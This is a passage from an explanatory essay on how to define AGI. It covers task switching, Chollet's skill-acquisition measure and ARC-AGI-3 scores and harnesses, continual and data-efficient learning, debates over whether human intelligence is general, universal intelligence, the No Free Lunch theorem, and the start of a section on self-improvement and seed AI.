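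How high the minimum should be depends on the purpose of the definition. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) replies to Wang's definition, which focuses on how a system copes with limited knowledge and resources. It argues that success at tasks should count for somewhat more, which would fit better with how we use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts. Marcus's requirement of human-like reliability and METR's demand for expert work would both exclude the beginner.

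### A genius who needs a reset

A third system does almost any task brilliantly, but an operator has to reset it before each new one, which erases everything from the previous task. If each task is self-contained, the reset does no harm and even prevents the interference that Gupta and colleagues found, though needing it makes the system seem the opposite of fluid. People do the same thing when they start a new chat to change the subject.

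Suppose the operator automates the reset and it takes a millisecond. For self-contained tasks, no user could tell this system from one that switches fluidly, so a definition based on results can't exclude it just because it resets. In that sense, fluid switching isn't necessary for doing a wide range of tasks well.

One remaining problem when the tasks are connected is that somebody or something has to decide when a task has ended. If a system relies on its operator to notice the change, and the guest at the desk mentions chest pains in the middle of a question about checkout, the system will keep discussing checkout times until the operator signals it to switch.

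The other problem is that people often interrupt one task with another and then return to it. A receptionist who stops checking in a guest to answer the phone doesn't have to ask for the guest's passport again afterwards, but the reset system would. It would also write the afternoon's budget without knowing about a price rise it had discovered that morning. Akinrele and colleagues describe a milder version of this in current systems, which often need users or external software to reintroduce information they have already had.

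The system could solve much of this by keeping notes, as it could with other gaps in memory. Whether AGI requires fluid switching therefore depends on whether the definition covers only separate tasks or also combining them.

### What switching adds to breadth

A simple experiment could separate fluidity from breadth. A tester chooses 20 tasks that two systems can both do. In the first round, the tester announces each task and asks ten questions about it together. In the second, the tester shuffles similar questions into one long session without announcing the changes of task. Suppose one system scores 90 percent and then 88, and the other scores 90 and then 65. Judged only by the list of tasks they can do, the systems would be equally general, but only the first could work at a hotel desk, where requests change without warning.

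It is reasonable to require fluid switching as well as breadth. That means a system should be able to do its tasks in the order they arrive, without someone else separating them. People also do worse when tasks are mixed, so the fair standard allows a system's performance to drop as much as a person's does.

But a third system that scored 30 percent in both rounds would be perfectly fluid, and the size of the drop wouldn't show how little it could do. Shuffling also wouldn't show how any of the three systems would handle a twenty-first task, because all the questions come from tasks they already know.

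## Learning tasks the system has never met

When a system faces a task unlike any it knows, the result depends on whether it can learn. Several definitions of AGI make this ability the central requirement. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts all the definitions along two axes, one of which is whether they require a system to learn tasks or to do them already.

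### Four definitions based on learning

Shanahan's 2015 definition of artificial general intelligence is AI that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human, with no limit on how long the learning takes. A machine that needed 500 years of practice to learn each trade would meet this definition, although it would have little practical use.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Wang defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. "Insufficient" means that the system has limited memory and computing power, often has to answer before it has considered everything, and must accept tasks that its designers didn't foresee. A program that alphabetizes names perfectly isn't intelligent by this definition because it never adapts, while a baby is intelligent even though she can do hardly anything yet. Wang doesn't specify a level of ability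 that a system has to reach.

In a 2025 overview of the field, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett also treats intelligence as adaptation, and defines AGI as an "artificial scientist". Scientists learn from the examples they receive, but they also have to decide which experiments they would learn most from. A student who masters every course but never thinks to test anything could meet Shanahan's definition, yet would make a poor scientist. It is unclear how good at experimenting a system must be to meet Bennett's standard, since everyone experiments with the taps in an unfamiliar shower but few people could do professional research.

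In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which includes the speed of learning that Shanahan leaves out. The 500-year apprentice would do very badly on this measure.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks and many ways of teaching each one. For a single task, a simplified version is:

efficiency = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

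- Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task.
- Priors are what the system already knew about the task at the start, including anything its developers built in.
- Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from what the system practised. If the test only repeats the practice questions, the difficulty is close to zero, so memorising the answers earns almost nothing.

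Suppose three systems learn a new card game and each reaches a score of 80. System A needs ten examples and System B needs a million. System C also needs only ten, but its developers built in most of the game's strategy. In the table, which uses invented numbers, one unit of priors or experience is what a single example teaches, and the generalisation difficulty is 1 for all three systems.

| System | Skill | Priors | Experience | Efficiency |
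|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 10 | 0.8 |
| B | 80 | 90 | 1,000,000 | 0.00008 |
| C | 80 | 9,990 | 10 | 0.008 |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank A, B and C equally. By Chollet's measure, A is about 10,000 times as efficient as B, and 100 times as efficient as C because C's developers did most of the learning for it.

Nobody can fill in such a table for a real system, because Chollet defines the quantities using the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find that length. Testers can only approximate the measure by choosing tasks that are unlike anything the system has practised and for which prior knowledge helps little, then counting how much experience the system needs.

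### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds tests of this kind. It defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". In its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The third test consists of 135 small games (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

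The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by trying things. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine lessons from earlier ones.

The design addresses each part of Chollet's measure. To limit the value of priors, the games use only ideas that young children have, such as that objects persist and fall, and avoid letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go". To make generalisation difficult, ARC Prize keeps 110 of the games private and checks that they differ. If one program can solve two games with half the code that separate solutions would need, the games are probably too similar.

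To measure experience, ARC Prize counts actions. The score for a level is:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level. A system that needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores 25 percent on that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than people. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a system that matched people on the first three levels and needed twice as many actions on the last two would score 55 percent.

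Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a system can reason for any length of time between actions. The score therefore reflects how many actions the system needs, but not how much computing it uses.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the human score as 100 percent. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two of them solved it completely. Each game is therefore solvable by some people, but a typical person can't solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48 percent.

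### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. The table shows selected results with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal setup and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter uses the developer's own methods for preserving the model's reasoning between moves.

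| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 81.2 percent score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* had given 79 percent in November. The model's 97.7 percent score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. The harness was presumably the adapter, since the same list gives the adapter scores for Gemini and GPT-6.2 Astra.

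With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games, and acknowledged that this hadn't happened.

Astra was much less cost-efficient than the human testers. Its 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried. The phrase "as efficiently as a human can" could refer to either actions or money. Chollet's measure favours counting actions because it takes account of experience but not electricity, though an employer would care about both.

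Smaller systems have also improved. ARC Prize runs a competition for open-source systems that work offline on limited hardware, and Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part in December with a score of 72.56 percent.

### Which system took the test

The choice of harness changes the ranking as well as the scores. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness and loses to it with the adapter. Which model is the better learner therefore depends on what counts as part of the system.

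OpenAI raised this problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. OpenAI found that the harness used at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and the oldest moves disappeared once the record grew too long. OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products, one that kept the reasoning and another that summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

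According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup to make comparisons fair. Since September, it has reported results with both harnesses. Its testing policy says the standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws a stronger conclusion in its title. ARC Prize's results give this some support. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter, even with reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7 percent with the standard harness at maximum effort. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3 percent with similar settings. The comparison is rough because the two models played different sets of games, but the gap is too large for the harness alone to explain Astra's score.

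There are good reasons to count the adapter as part of the system. The human testers didn't forget their plans after every move, so a model that keeps its reasoning plays under conditions closer to theirs. The adapter also contains no information about the games, and OpenAI uses the same methods for ordinary work.

A harness that people design around particular games is different. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 percent with a harness from Duke University. In another, it scored zero either way. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats this as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. Much of the understanding in the first game may have come from the people who built the harness, just as most of System C's strategy came from its developers.

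In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) objects more broadly that someone who chooses a model's prompt or decides what it should look up is still adapting the system to the task, so the human "has been moved, not removed". The objection applies to some harnesses more than others. A tester could find out how much a harness depends on its designers' knowledge of the tasks by requiring the designers to finish it before anyone chooses the tasks.

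*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. As it plays, the agent writes down the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and scripts it can reuse. It makes these discoveries itself, but it follows a routine that Frieder built specifically for the competition. The result shows that the agent can learn unfamiliar games with this routine, but it is weaker evidence that the agent could learn unfamiliar office work the same way.

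### Whether ARC Prize moved the threshold

In September, ARC Prize said that GPT-6 Astra represented meaningful progress but that it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. It said it had made clear at launch that saturating the test (scoring so high that little was left to measure) wouldn't be "proof of achieving AGI". Yet ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* had used the gap between people and AI as evidence that we "do not yet have AGI".

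If AGI must be able to learn *any* skill that a person can, a low score on simple games can prove that a system isn't AGI, but a high score can't prove that it is, because most skills remain untested. Many reasonable tests work this way. For example, failing an eye test shows that someone isn't fit to drive, but passing doesn't show that they drive well.

ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Running a business or raising a child lacks these features.

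Practice could also inflate the scores. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved a puzzle from an earlier test using that test's number-to-colour code, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Its training had probably included many such puzzles. Developers could also train models on thousands of generated games that resemble ARC-AGI-3's. The action count starts when a game begins, so it doesn't measure how much a model practised beforehand.

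The criticism that the threshold keeps moving is stronger against the series of tests as a whole. The paper calls the gap between AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target" and says the test will need new versions as AI improves. If a harder test always follows a saturated one, no system can ever qualify. In December 2024, Chollet suggested a way to end the series, writing that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This resembles Legg's proposal to declare success when people try hard to find a failure and cannot.

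By that rule, ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI is principled, since the definition stayed the same and only the test became too easy. ARC-AGI-4 will be a better test of ARC Prize's consistency. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch it in early 2027 and is aiming for tasks that require new ideas. The threshold will stay the same if ordinary people find these tasks easy, but if only a gifted inventor can do them, ARC Prize will have changed the reference group and should change its definition to match.

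### Learning that lasts

A system could get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and remember nothing about the games the next day. The test requires a player to carry lessons from one level to the next, but not from one game to the next. Continual learning means retaining what is learned during use for later tasks. Someone could reasonably require it of AGI, because a worker who learned every job quickly but forgot it overnight would never become experienced.

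Training a model on a new task changes its weights, the numbers that also store its existing skills. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that this can erase what a neural network learned earlier, a problem now known as catastrophic forgetting. For this reason, developers usually fix the weights before release rather than let the model learn permanently from every conversation. After that, the model can still learn from the material in its context window or from files that the system keeps.

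One reply to the demand for continual learning is that such files are enough. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, yet his agent's notes outlast any one context window. But keeping a record is different from keeping a skill. In a study that Milner published in 1962, Henry Molaison, who had amnesia, practised tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He got better over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. An agent with good notes might have the opposite problem, with a record of its practice but no lasting skill.

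A tester can compare the two by measuring savings, a method that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced in 1885. The idea is to see how much less effort it takes to learn something the second time:

savings = (first attempt − later attempt) / first attempt

If a system needs 200 actions to solve a game, does unrelated work for a month and then needs only 60 to solve it again, its savings (the reduction in actions) are 70 percent. The calculation is the same whether the system stored what it learned in its weights or in a file. The tester could also use a related game the second time, to see whether the system had learned something more general than the solution to the first.

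Another reply is that Chollet's measure already covers forgetting if the tester applies it over a long enough period. Suppose a person needs 100 actions to do a task the first time and 20 each time after that, while a system that forgets needs 100 every time. After doing the task ten times, the person has used 280 actions and the system 1,000. On this view, continual learning needn't be a separate condition, but a test lasting a few minutes can't show that a system learns as efficiently as a person.

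### Learning from little data

Joscha Bach objects to how current models learn before they are tested. He told Musser in September 2026 that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us" and would have read far less than people have, while learning and reasoning much better. This is too strict as a definition of AGI, because it would exclude a machine that had read as much as an ordinary adult and learned from it equally well.

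A more moderate version would require AGI to learn from about as much data as a person does. Current models are very far from this if you count words. By the usual estimates, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by her early teens. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is over 100,000 times as much.

Evolution gave people a head start, as a common reply points out, but the human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, while Llama 3's training text would fill tens of thousands of gigabytes. Evolution involved an enormous amount of trial and error, but it could pass on only what fitted in the genome and the cell around it. Another reply points out that children also learn from what they see, and that images contain far more data than text. But children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so vision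 can't be essential to learning from so few words.

Chollet's measure doesn't settle the dispute, because the result depends on when experience starts to count. If it counts only from when a model first sees a game, everything from training is treated as priors, and Astra needs less experience than people do. If it counts from the beginning of training, the training text is included, and Astra looks more like System B. ARC Prize reduces the difference by choosing games where ordinary knowledge helps little, but can't eliminate it.

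Some systems do learn from very little data. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the test's own puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network and solved 13 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with about 30 seconds of computing for each. But neither system could do an unrelated task such as explaining a tax form, so learning from little data doesn't make a system general. Astra can learn a wide range of things after an enormous amount of training.

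If AGI is judged by results, that education is part of building the machine and no reason to deny that it is intelligent. Developers provide it once, and every copy benefits. Bach's objection still matters for tasks with too little data. Doctors facing a new disease may have records from only a dozen patients, and a system that needs thousands can't help them, even if it learns games quickly.

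## Whether human intelligence is general

Most definitions of AGI use people as the example of general intelligence. ARC Prize defines AGI as a machine that can acquire any skill a human can, and Legg defines it as one that can do what people typically can. If people are specialists, a machine could meet either definition without being general.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in computing, called human intelligence "quite specialized" and the term AGI "kind of a misnomer" in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He went further on a podcast in December 2025, saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. LeCun made the full argument in his February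 2026 paper with Goldfeder and colleagues.

### The case that people are specialists

Evolution favoured the abilities that kept our ancestors alive, such as walking, seeing and planning. These abilities feel easy to us but are hard for computers, and chess, which feels hard to us, turned out to be much easier for them. This pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, suggests that our sense of what is easy depends more on our evolutionary history than on the tasks themselves.

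Goldfeder and colleagues add that people can't perceive their own blind spots, and feel general because they rarely think about the tasks they can't do. Even the best human performers may be weak by an outside standard. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, but he is no match for a good chess program, and such programs are no longer particularly hard to write. LeCun explained on the podcast that brains lack the speed and memory to search through enough possible moves. On this view, people adapt very well within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for, but it is circular to define generality by that range and then conclude that humans are general.

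Carlsen's losses to chess programs don't show that the range of human abilities is especially narrow, because any system can do fewer tasks when the required standard is higher. Carlsen fails at chess if the standard is the best program, but most adults can learn to play a sensible game with some practice.

A better example would be a task that people can't learn at all. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which many animals do far better than we do, but some blind people learn to detect walls and parked cars by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes.

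Hassabis replied to the chess example by pointing out that humans invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Evolution can't have selected anyone for designing aircraft, so the abilities it did select must extend far beyond their original uses. This is good evidence that human intelligence is broad, but the problem of blind spots again makes it impossible to tell how broad, because any list of human achievements leaves out whatever humans were unable to achieve.

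### Learning anything computable

Hassabis's main objection was that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system's architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and AI foundation models as "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and it can calculate anything an ordinary computer can.

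There is a good case that people can calculate anything computable, since someone with unlimited paper and patience could carry out any program by hand, one step at a time. But a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory could do the same, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

Learning is harder than calculating, because the learner has to find the right procedure. A clerk can follow a procedure for predicting eclipses without being able to discover it from records of the sky. In the 1960s the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved that no single program can identify every computable function from examples alone, however many it is given. If brains are equivalent to computers, Hassabis's claim can be literally true only if "learning" includes being told the method.

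Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". For example, a rule that turns the answers to 60 yes-or-no questions into a single verdict has to cover about a billion billion possible sets of answers. Most such rules have no pattern, so the only way to know one is to store a verdict for every set, which would take over 100 million gigabytes.

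The same argument shows that no possible machine is universal either. With 300 questions, a typical rule would need more verdicts than there are atoms in the observable universe. The reply therefore shows that people aren't universal, which Hassabis had already conceded, but it gives no reason to single people out as narrow. Hassabis's own argument shows at most what people could do with unlimited resources. Neither argument shows how many *worthwhile* tasks a person can learn in a lifetime, which matters more for a definition of AGI.

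### Two axes and a replacement for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues classify definitions by whether a system must learn tasks or already do them, and by which tasks are in scope. The table gives examples for some combinations.

| Which tasks? | Learn them | Do them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | – | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence |
| Anything important | Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | – |
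| Anything humans can do | ARC Prize's definition | Hendrycks and colleagues' definition |
| Anything important that humans can do | – | OpenAI's charter |

Goldfeder and colleagues also require a good definition to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. In their view, a definition that covers everything computable isn't feasible, and one that covers only human tasks is inconsistent because it claims to be general. But the charge of inconsistency relies on an unusually strict reading of "general". A general practitioner, for example, doesn't perform heart surgery. They answer that the wording matters when it names a whole field's goal, because researchers who equate "general" with "human" may aim too low.

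Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. This resembles Chollet's approach, but they reject his use of human intelligence as the benchmark.

SAI has trouble meeting the requirements its proponents set. They don't define "utility", so a tester can't tell which tasks outside the human range count. A tester who measures speed also has to choose some tasks and a level of skill to reach, which brings back the problem of listing tasks. SAI also still depends on human performance, which a system has to exceed.

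SAI also involves generality, because a system that could adapt to exceed people at everything they do would be an extremely general learner. Goldfeder and colleagues write that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. The two ideas are compatible if one general learner produces many specialists, much as a medical school turns similar students into surgeons and psychiatrists. The word "specialised" would then describe the specialists better than the learner that produced them.

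### Universal intelligence

Legg had tried to do without the human yardstick long before this dispute. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which he wrote with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions on the basis of what it has seen so far.
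- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It determines the probability of each observation and reward that the agent receives after an action.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on the "reference machine", the computer chosen to run the program.
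- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means that the products are added together, and Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

Simpler environments count for more for two reasons. There are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter also want to reward agents that follow Occam's razor by preferring simple explanations. If a test-taker has to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but we consider 10 the intelligent answer.

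Suppose there were only two environments, a coin-guessing game with a complexity of 3 bits and chess with a complexity of 10 bits. These figures are invented, and the real complexity of chess would be much higher. The coin-guessing game has a weight of 1/8, and chess has a weight of 1/1,024.

| Agent | Reward in the coin game | Reward in chess | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0 | 1 | 0/8 + 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001 |
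| Simple learner | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8/8 + 0/1,024 = 0.1 |

The simple learner scores about 100 times as high as the chess program. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a basic program that records which actions have brought rewards, because the basic program can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly for a real agent, because there are infinitely many environments and because K, like the program lengths in Chollet's measure, is uncomputable. To be sure a program is the shortest, you would have to know what every shorter program does, and there is no general way to tell which of those will ever finish running. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating Υ from a random sample of environments, and Legg and Veness later tried to turn the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*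 (2011).

The choice of reference machine causes a deeper problem. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 3 bits to describe and the coin game 10. The chess program would then score 0.125 and the simple learner about 0.0008, so their ranking would reverse. Legg and Hutter expected such effects to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Legg returned to the human yardstick because the choice of machine is arbitrary.

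The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Simplicity is a poor guide to importance, since the formula gives a trivial guessing game more weight than the whole of medicine.

Goldfeder and colleagues object to universal intelligence because no finite system could perform strongly across all computable environments. But universal intelligence is a scale with no pass mark, so it can still rank two agents that are both far from the top. They also say it emphasises ability over adaptability. However, the agent isn't told which environment it is in, so one that learns quickly will generally collect more reward.

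Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would do well on their measure. They wrote that much of the brain processes information from the senses and is therefore "quite specialised", so some machine-learning algorithms might score almost as well as people. LeCun later described human intelligence in almost the same words.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that the No Free Lunch theorem makes a truly general system impossible. They summarise it as showing that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems in the 1990s, states more exactly in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that all algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. For a learning algorithm, performance means accuracy on cases that weren't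 in its training data.

For example, suppose a machine has three buttons, and each either turns on a light or doesn't. A learner presses the first two, sees the light turn on both times, and has to predict what the third will do. Two of the eight possible machines match these results, and the third button turns on the light in only one of them. If all eight machines are equally likely, predicting "on" and predicting "off" are each right half the time. The same would be true after a thousand buttons, because the earlier results would be no evidence about the next one.

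The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method outperforms any other on average if all possible problems are weighted equally. This would make general intelligence impossible only if all possible problems were equally likely in our world. Equal weighting also has absurd consequences. Scientists usually prefer the method that has best predicted new data, but Wolpert shows that, under equal weighting, choosing the method with the worst record would work just as well. He doesn't recommend this, and he stresses that the theorems don't endorse equal weighting.

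Equal weighting would be just as bad for specialists. A protein-folding program succeeds because real proteins follow regular patterns. It would do no better than guessing if its performance were averaged over every possible way proteins could fold. So the theorem gives no general advantage to narrow systems. An algorithm has to suit the problems it faces, but those problems can vary widely if they share some structure.

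Real problems seem to share structure. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe a version of the theorem for a finite set of equally likely problems. It holds only if every way of shuffling the outcomes of any problem in the set produces another problem in the set. For example, someone searching a real landscape for its highest point has slopes to follow, but shuffling the heights at random would remove those slopes. A set of real landscapes doesn't include all these shuffled versions, and Igel and Toussaint conclude that practical sets of problems are unlikely to meet the condition.

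Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) similarly point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real datasets are often highly compressible, whereas almost all random data can't be compressed much. At most about one random string in 500 has a description even 10 bits shorter than itself. They also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to neural networks designed for pictures. The networks fitted the true labels better than random ones, even though the data had no visual structure. This suggests that a preference for simple patterns can help a system well outside the field it was designed for.

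Wolpert points out that showing problems aren't equally likely doesn't tell us which algorithm suits the real distribution, and that a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption. Legg and Hutter are right that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, since they don't weight environments equally, but they still need to defend the weights they chose. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) offers one defence, arguing that if a computer program generates the problem, it is reasonable to treat all programs as equally likely, which favours structured problems. Anyone who doubts that premise can rely on the evidence from real data instead.

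Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. This is a good objection to the idea that a system could master everything computable, but it assumes that effort on one task doesn't help with another. Sometimes it does, as when knowing Spanish makes Italian easier to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and can hurt when they compete. They also allow that one system might match the specialists if it sent each task to a specialised part of itself. Judged by its results, such a system would be general, even though its parts were specialised.

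### Generality relative to a set of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a system is general only relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of success and a budget of resources such as time and memory. His definition of AGI has nine conditions, including breadth, learning and robustness, and all of them depend on these choices.

Suppose a system can do all paperwork but no plumbing, and the definition requires it to succeed at at least 90 percent of tasks. It passes for a property manager whose work is 5 percent plumbing, because it succeeds at the other 95 percent. The same system fails for a manager whose work is 20 percent plumbing. Majumdar proves the general result in much the same way, by putting all the weight first on a task the agent can do and then on one it can't.

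He also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being AGI. His proof doesn't show this for every system, because it requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If that rate is 10 percent, a system that succeeds at every task in the current mix will meet the breadth condition until tasks it can't do make up more than 10 percent of the mix. But a system that already fails at 9.9 percent could stop being AGI after a tiny change.

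Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined unless they specify the tasks and resources. That is a good reason to specify them, but it doesn't make the concept useless. Divers find the word "waterproof" helpful, even though it is incomplete until a watchmaker gives a depth.

His claim that humans don't satisfy "any formal notion of generality" is less convincing, because under his own framework people can be general relative to one mix of tasks and narrow relative to another. This also removes much of the conflict between LeCun and Hassabis. People can do almost none of the tasks that are computable, but they can learn to solve an enormous range of the problems that arise in farming, medicine, engineering and family life.

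A definition can therefore compare machines with people without claiming that people can learn everything, as long as it specifies which human tasks it means. The choice of tasks can decide whether a machine qualifies. A machine that could design drugs, control a fusion reactor and predict the weather but couldn't follow a conversation would be able to do a broad range of a national laboratory's work but very little of a hotel receptionist's.

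## Self-improvement and rewriting its own code

People build computers and AI, so a machine that could do everything people do would seem able to build a better machine or improve itself. Some people treat this as a likely result of AGI. Others make it part of the definition, often by saying that a real AGI would rewrite its own code.

### The ultraintelligent machine and seed AI

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never need to invent anything else, in a passage that Yudkowsky (2013) quotes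 in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

Good's machine is superintelligent by definition, so his argument doesn't show that a human-level machine could improve itself. He also compares the machine with one person at a time. Thousands of people contribute to a modern AI system, and a machine smarter than each of them might still design worse machines than they do together.

Even if each machine could design a better one, the improvements might get smaller. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction grows only if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average. Suppose an AI's first improvement to itself adds 10 points to some measure of ability. If each improvement allows another half as large, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. If each improvement is instead 10 percent larger than the last, the total passes 570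 after 20 rounds and keeps growing.

Yudkowsky argues that the gains from self-improvement might shrink, because many problems require exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance. They might also grow, because an AI could use its discoveries to make its own mind larger or faster. People made all their progress in farming, science and computing without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. A definition that requires self-improvement therefore has to specify how much, since a single small gain and an intelligence explosion would otherwise both qualify.

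Yudkowsky also coined the term "seed AI". LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as an AGI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its source code without human intervention, probably starting from minimal intelligence. In the original proposal, however, self-improvement would begin to help only once a system had some general intelligence, and programmers would do most of the work until then.

### A machine that proves its improvements

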